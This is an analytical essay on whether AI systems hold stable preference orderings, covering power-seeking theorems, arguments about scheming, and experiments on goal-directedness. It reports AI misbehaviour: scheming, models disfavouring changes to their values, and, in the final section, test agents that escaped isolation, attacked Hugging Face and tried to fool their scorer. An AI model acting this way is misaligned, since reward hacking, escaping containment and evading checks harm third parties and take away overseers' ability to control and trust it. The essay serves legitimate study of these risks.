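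Goal Realization holds even for an ordering that an observer made up, because it is a fact about orderings. Pumps would help keep the water near 40 meters whether or not the program cares about the water. Goal Pursuit is a claim about what systems do, so it holds only if the observer's ordering predicts their behavior.

### The power-seeking theorems

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that they took to show that most goals favor keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In their model, an agent moves between states, and a *reward function* gives each state a number. They consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the states and count how many make a given choice best.

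Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and stay forever in one of two places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three endings. In four of the six, the best ending is in the room, so an agent that cares mainly about the long run avoids shutdown.

The theorems assume that a single reward function governs everything the agent does, so they can't show that trained systems have such an ordering. Thorstad notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit make a similar assumption, and that it may not be obvious, but he concentrates on other problems.

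One of his examples is *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has seven states in which the agent only counts sheep, the example above has ten possible endings instead of three. The best ending is now in Dreamland for 70 percent of the assignments, in the room for 20 percent, and shutdown for 10 percent. By the same reasoning as before, most agents will enter Dreamland.

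Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognize the dream states as nearly identical and value them about equally. But that reply depends on how agents actually evaluate states, so they could no longer rely on counting assignments. If they instead accept the conclusion, developers could easily make an agent harmless by giving it a Dreamland. Thorstad also points out that the theorems allow an agent to shut itself down if it ranks shutdown highest. His criticism is convincing because an agent's behavior depends on the ordering it has, not on how many others it could have had.

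Thorstad discusses an earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), that has the same limitation. Their agent values the state of every region of the universe but gives some regions more weight than others. It can burn a bit (a unit of order) in one region to get the energy to restore a bit in another. If a bit has a weight of 1 in the region where humans live and 3 elsewhere, each transfer out of the human region gains 2 units of value per time step. If designers reverse the weights, the agent moves resources into the human region instead. The model shows what an agent would do with a given ordering over the whole universe, but Thorstad objects that it gives no reason to expect the human region to have a low weight.

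In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that a highly trained agent may come to optimize goals represented inside it, and that different reward settings would produce different goals. Such goals would supply the ordering the theorems assume. Thorstad replies that the speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument.

### The dispute over goal realism

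Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that AI systems will have goals of this kind. They describe *goal realism* as the view that goals are fundamental and explain behavior. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that talk about goals is just a way of classifying patterns of behavior. On this view, an AI learns many rules of thumb that activate in different contexts, and people may or may not describe them collectively as a goal. In the terms used here, a goal realist expects AI systems to hold preference orderings, while a reductionist expects people to attribute orderings to them.

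Their main target is AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's argument about scheming. According to this argument, a schemer with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training in order to pursue that goal later, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific goal to do equally well. This means there are "more" possible schemers, so training is more likely to produce a schemer than an honest system, other things being equal.

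Belrose and Pope answer that counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training will produce. Their example is a neural network that researchers trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in four-digit addition. Such networks learn to add, although by the same reasoning they should fail on new problems, because almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong.

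Someone could try to save Carlsmith's argument by counting only possible goals, on the grounds that goals come first and behavior follows from them. Belrose and Pope attack this view, goal realism, to rule out that defense. Belrose later called that part of their essay "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accept some form of counting.

They give several reasons to reject goal realism. One concerns what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", a part of the system that holds the goal. If someone changed the goal in the slot, the rest of the system would pursue the new one just as well. This flexibility is inefficient, because the system has to keep information that is useless for its present goal but might be useful for another. A program that only ever keeps a reservoir at 40 meters doesn't need information about how to run it at 10. The argument is reasonable for a system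 with one job but weaker for one that developers train to follow many different instructions, since that system needs the extra information anyway. In such a system, though, the user may be the one who puts the goal in the slot.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a system's internal objective might be a poor guide to what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate possible operation plans. A second program, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a huge number of plans to choose from, the planner will probably find one that exploits flaws in the estimates, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It won't pick a plan that involves blackmailing the hospital's managers into canceling all surgery.

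The planner has an ordering, because it represents the estimates and uses them to choose. But the ordering ranks written plans, and Belrose and Pope are right that it doesn't make the planner pursue fewer lawsuits by every available means. Patients who need surgery still don't get it. So the example weakens the claims about resources and resistance but supports the claim that a badly specified target does harm.

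Their other argument concerns the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most of the dots are flies, a frog with either aim eats equally well, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Belrose and Pope think Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has a precise inner goal. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

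That may be enough for a frog in its usual pond. But if someone throws black pellets, an observer who says the frog wants flies and one who says it wants dots will make different predictions, even if neither believes in inner goals. The reductionist still has to find out which pattern continues in new conditions. Belrose and Pope acknowledge this. Their open questions include which patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations and how the patterns affect the long-term behavior of agents built from language models.

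Some readers thought the essay left out better arguments for goals. One commenter suggested training could produce something like a goal slot for the same reason it produces networks that generalize. General-purpose search is a compact way to handle many problems, so it may be easier to learn than many separate rules. The commenter thought the case against goal realism was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans, and that most of the reasoning was too confused to be much evidence about either.

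Another reply objected that Carlsmith's report also has arguments that don't depend on counting. In one, a system acquires a goal that happens to correlate with good performance in training, and later starts scheming to protect that goal. In the other, training turns the system into a schemer because this is the smallest change that gets it the highest reward. Both are attempts to explain how a system would come to hold an ordering, and the claim about scheming needs such an explanation.

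*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes the essay at length and agrees that the counting argument provides almost no evidence for scheming.

Belrose and Pope make a good case against assuming that every capable AI has a neat inner goal. But their reductionism about goals is compatible with a system whose rules of thumb lead it to gather resources in one new situation after another. If those rules produced the behavior reliably, it would be just as dangerous as if it came from an inner goal.

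### If prediction is all there is to having a goal

*Interpretationists* reject the contrast between an attributed goal and a real one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, on their view, a system has beliefs and desires if people can suitably interpret its behavior as rational given them. The paper quotes Dennett, who introduced the intentional stance, as writing that anything whose behavior we can predict well by taking this stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

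One of the paper's examples comes from Park and colleagues, who in 2023 built simulated characters that use a language model to decide what to do. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, little would connect her many conversations that day or explain why the party took shape. The program also has a process that considers the characters' goals when they decide whether to pay attention to something new, so an observer can find the goal in the program as well as in the behavior.

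In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasize that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes such as beliefs and desires. It doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to language models and call their version "objective interpretationism". Goldstein compares desires to tectonic plates, which exist if they are part of the best theory of geology. Beliefs and desires likewise exist if they are part of the best theory of behavior, whether or not the system has structured internal representations. Attributing a desire to a system is therefore a factual claim and not just a convenient way of speaking.

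Goldstein also thinks researchers should stop looking for a single set of beliefs and desires for a whole language model, because each conversation is roughly its own agent and different conversations can have different desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

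*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) describes users who believe that a new being has emerged over weeks of talking to a chatbot. They give it a name, such as Aura, and often say that it has projects of its own. They may have plenty of evidence that Aura behaves consistently when talking to them. But this doesn't show that the same model has Aura's projects when it talks to anybody else. A plan to gather resources over many conversations would need a preference ordering that continues from one conversation to the next.

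Interpretationism removes one possible reply to the argument for AI risk, that a system's goals are unreal just because observers attributed them. That reply fails if the attribution keeps predicting what the system does. But calling the goals real doesn't improve the predictions. An interpretationist who says that the dam program wants the water at 40 meters still has to find out what the program does when a gate jams or somebody changes its target.

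Looking inside the system can help predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. An engineer who finds the program comparing whole seasons of water levels has a reason to expect it to order pumps, even if it has never done so. But finding representations isn't enough, because a model could represent the water level accurately without being disposed to do anything about it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation.

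### Orderings attributed only after the fact

Suppose the engineer has only an ordering that she fitted to last year's log. She hasn't tested it on anything since, and she knows nothing about how the program works.

| Claim | Weakest condition it needs | If the ordering only fits the past |
|---|---|---|
| A badly specified target leads to harm | The ordering predicts behavior in familiar conditions | Stands if people know the target in some other way |
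| The system will pursue resources | The ordering predicts behavior in new conditions | Weakens to the claim that resources would be useful |
| The system will resist correction that nobody has yet tried | Something inside the system represents the ordering and uses it to select actions | Fails |

The claim about harm stands because it doesn't need her ordering. People often know a system's target because they chose it themselves, as the user of the Outcome Pump did. If the dam's owners told the program to hold the gauge at 40 meters, and it reliably follows their instructions, then a faulty gauge will lead to a flood. Without knowing this, nobody can predict the flood from her ordering, though it could still happen.

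The claim about resources weakens because her ordering shows only that pumps would help keep the water near 40 meters, which is no reason to expect the program to buy any. But the dam's owners want the water at that level, and they may buy the pumps or tell the program to. The pressure to gather resources then comes from people, who can also gather too much. A company could use a very capable AI to take land or electricity that others need, even if the AI had no preference ordering of its own.

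The prediction that the program will resist correction fails, because an ordering that exists only in the engineer's notes gives the program no reason to protect anything. Its owners have little reason to make it resist them, since they will want to change its target when their needs change. They may have a reason to make it resist other people, for instance by telling it to ignore a regulator's shutdown orders. Predicting whether it would ignore those orders requires knowing how reliably it follows such instructions.

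## Evidence on whether AI systems have stable preference orderings

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how hard language models work at a goal that somebody else gives them. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A weak model may do badly however hard it tries, so they compared each model's results with the best it could have managed by making full use of its own abilities:

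goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks, chosen from several between 5 and 10 centimeters high. Two blocks picked at random give a tower of 15 centimeters on average. If a model can measure blocks well enough to build towers averaging 18 centimeters, but its towers average only 17, it scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

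Each measurement of a block's height was noisy, but the models could repeat it to get a better estimate. The researchers first tested how well each model could measure by asking it for the height of a single block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take more measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but most models fell clearly short on some tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not nearly to the level its abilities allowed.

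This experiment is about predictive attribution. Everitt and colleagues supply the ordering, in which taller towers are better, and measure how well the model's behavior follows it. If a model scores low because it stops measuring early, it may have only a weak preference for taller towers, or it may also rank short answers above long ones. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, but the experiment tested only the goal in the prompt. A score can also be too high if the model was already working below its ability when it measured the single block.

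In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a model can follow the goal in its prompt and still have a habit that the goal doesn't explain. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares toward a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time.

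Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Whatever the reason, an observer would predict its moves better by assuming that it had a weak preference for keys as well as the goal given in the prompt.

### Choices between outcomes

A model might also have preferences that nobody wrote into a prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them in 23 models with a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and fitted utilities to the answers. They allowed an outcome's utility to vary somewhat from one answer to the next:

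P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If the average utility is 1 for the parrot and 0 for property rights, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate fell below 1 percent in the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

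This is strong evidence that a preference ordering can predict large models' answers to such questions, but weaker evidence about what they would do, because the models never receive the outcomes they choose. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, which bears on whether an AI would resist correction. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

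A model's choice between two outcomes can depend on which one is listed first, so Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the results. Under this method, a model that always picks the first option would split 50–50 on every pair and seem indifferent between all outcomes, even though its answers are perfectly predictable from the order of the options. Combining the orders is a reasonable way to remove this bias, but the resulting utilities predict the average of the two answers better than they predict either one. Larger models answered more consistently across versions of the same question, so the problem seems to shrink as models grow.

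The preferences a model states can also differ from those inferred from many of its choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but when asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's. The denial could be inaccurate, or GPT-4o might have no single preference ordering that governs both kinds of answer. Having it allocate scarce medical supplies would test this better than asking it again.

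Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found larger shifts in preferences when they changed the prompt. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. Adding a sentence such as "you adore cheese" changed the models' choices between tasks involving cheese. A prompt that gave the model an evil persona changed its preferences much more. The utilities under that persona had a correlation of about −0.15 with those of the default assistant, so the assistant's preferences were little help in predicting the evil persona's choices.

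This result is compatible with large models having almost no preference cycles, because a model could have one consistent ordering as an assistant and a different one as a villain. But an observer who had fitted the assistant's ordering would make bad predictions once somebody changed the prompt.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model pursues the wrong goal, it should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

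error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. If a model gives the same wrong answer 30 times, all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is zero.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was only partly because harder problems usually take longer. When the researchers compared attempts at the same science question or software repair, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones,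 though success rates were similar.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent or about as consistent, and the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.50, of which 0.40 is bias and 0.10 is variance. A larger model has a bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06. Error-incoherence rises from 20 percent to 60 percent, even though the larger model's answers vary less.

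Inconsistent answers also don't show that a model lacks a stable ordering. A student who consistently wants to pass an exam may still guess differently each time she sees the same question, because she doesn't know the answer. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well an ordering predicts results, but it doesn't settle whether the model has one.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. The main problems had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training had meaningfully misspecified what counted as success, so the experiments could reveal little about whether a model had learned to pursue the wrong thing. The researchers worry that consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is badly specified. The dam program with the silted-up gauge would make this kind of error, flooding the same farms every time.

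### Changing a goal inside a network

Mazeika and colleagues estimated a model's utilities from its internal activity, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models. It is harder to show that a model uses this information.

Arghal and colleagues ran into this difficulty with GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and it recovered the rough positions of the model and the goal. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were good moves on the reconstructed one, so many of the mistakes seem to come from an inaccurate map. They also tried to change the model's moves by inserting internal activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This worked only when they changed all the model's layers at once and at certain points in the text. They describe the causal link between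 the internal activity and the moves as an open challenge.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. They gave it a series of programming tasks to do in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They could identify the next task from the outputs of 122 of the model's *attention heads* before it began to write the code for that task. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing. When they copied these outputs from a run in Python into a run in C++, the model usually started the same task in C++, with different code.

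In another experiment, the researchers made a larger set of 250 attention heads read the task list from a different prompt. The model then switched to the other prompt's task about 94 percent of the time. This shows that the model uses what these heads read, which is much stronger evidence than merely detecting a signal in them.

The researchers propose that the model keeps rereading the task list and comparing it with the code it has already written, rather than carrying its goal forward as it writes. The model processes text in 64 layers, and passing information from one word or symbol to a later one takes at least one layer. The task becomes readable only after about layer 40, so the model could pass it on only about 24 times, but the signal lasted well beyond 30 words and symbols. If they are right, changing the list should change the goal, because the model doesn't store the old one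 internally.

A system can have a goal without having a preference ordering. The heads identify the next task, but a simple list with a marker for the current item could do that without ranking one result above another. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of this size don't reliably stick to a goal when they meet an obstacle. Someone who found the goal inside the model would still not know what the model would do if its first plan failed.

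A much simpler agent gives better evidence of an ordering. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL (2025)* examines an agent that learns by trial and error to reach a given place in a maze. The agent heads for places whose internal representations more closely resemble the goal's. It went to the nearest place that resembled the goal even when there was a shorter route to the goal itself. When the researchers altered its representation of one patch of the maze, it systematically avoided that patch. This resemblance ranks places and guides the agent's choices, so it fits the definition of a held ordering, though the experiments are preliminary.

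Gilg and colleagues used the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B, a language model, to predict how much it preferred each task. For tasks not used to train the predictor, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the model's preferences. They called the pattern of activity behind these predictions a *preference vector*. When Gemma chose between two tasks, they added the vector to its representation of one task and subtracted it from its representation of the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, depending on which task got the addition. Adding a random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

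Because the vector gives every task a score, it can predict both Gemma's first choice and its second. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones under the default assistant, but lower under the evil persona. When the researchers used the same vector to steer six other personas, the probability of choosing the favored task still rose from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. So the personas seem to share part of the mechanism for comparing tasks, even though they rank the tasks differently. The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the personas.

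This is good evidence that Gemma has a preference ordering in a given context, but the ordering covers tasks the user offers. Gemma would need to rank whole futures to have a reason to resist correction, and the experiment doesn't show that it does.

### Rival explanations of the Hugging Face attack

Outside the laboratory, observers often have to infer a preference ordering from behavior that nobody planned to test. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to message one another. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

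Two accounts differ on what the agents wanted. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 26, 2026) that they seemed mainly to want to understand the program that would score them.

METR's main evidence is that the agents kept working after they had found a way to cheat. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours, they had a general method for producing the answers, but they expected the scorer to also read a record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. So they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compares them in *Axios' AI's agent containment problem is getting harder (2026)* to students who steal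 an answer key and then look for surveillance footage that could expose them.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up the check the agents feared, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. An observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass, but not what they believed about the scorer, would have expected them to submit the answers and stop.

Already having the answers doesn't fully rule out theft as a motive for the agents. If the scorer was going to check their work, stolen solutions that showed how to do the tasks properly would also have been useful. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by another of the investigators, lists finding solutions among the agents' reasons for joining the attack, although the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked.

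Solutions and knowledge of the scorer could both have been means to a passing score. Three further tests would help to separate these possibilities, assuming that the agents understood each situation and had the skill to act on it:

| Situation | If they want solutions | If they want to understand the scorer | If they want a passing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can reach the solutions but not the scorer | Take them | Leave them alone | Take them |
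| They can reach the scorer, but there are no solutions to steal | Leave it alone | Investigate it | Investigate it |
| They can reach both, but nobody will score them | Take the solutions | Investigate the scorer | Do neither |

Locking up the solutions would be enough to prevent another attack if the agents wanted only the solutions, but agents that wanted a passing score would look for another way to get one. METR's evidence best fits the explanation that they wanted a passing score, since this accounts for both their interest in the scorer and their less common interest in solutions. Some agents did risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd if each wanted only its own passing score. But other agents had already seen the illicit answers and thought the scorer would disqualify them, so they had less to lose.

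METR had better evidence than outward behavior alone because it could read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 records of their work. That reasoning may not give the real causes of what the agents did, and the investigators relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyze much of it. Still, an aim that an agent writes down can influence its later steps when it rereads the text, much as the coding model reread its task list.

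Written messages also let aims outlast the agents that started with them. Greenblatt describes one agent handing its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent then organized much of the effort to cheat. A plan can therefore continue across many separate runs without any model remembering it, as long as new agents read the messages and adopt the aim.

Hundreds of agents worked toward a common aim for days, which is not what the hot-mess paper would lead us to expect. But METR studied agents that had joined the message board, and a shared effort is easier to notice than thousands of separate failures. We can't tell from these records how often the other agents failed in ways that served no aim. The attack shows that AI agents can sustain an unwanted aim over a long task, but Hägele and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that they usually do.
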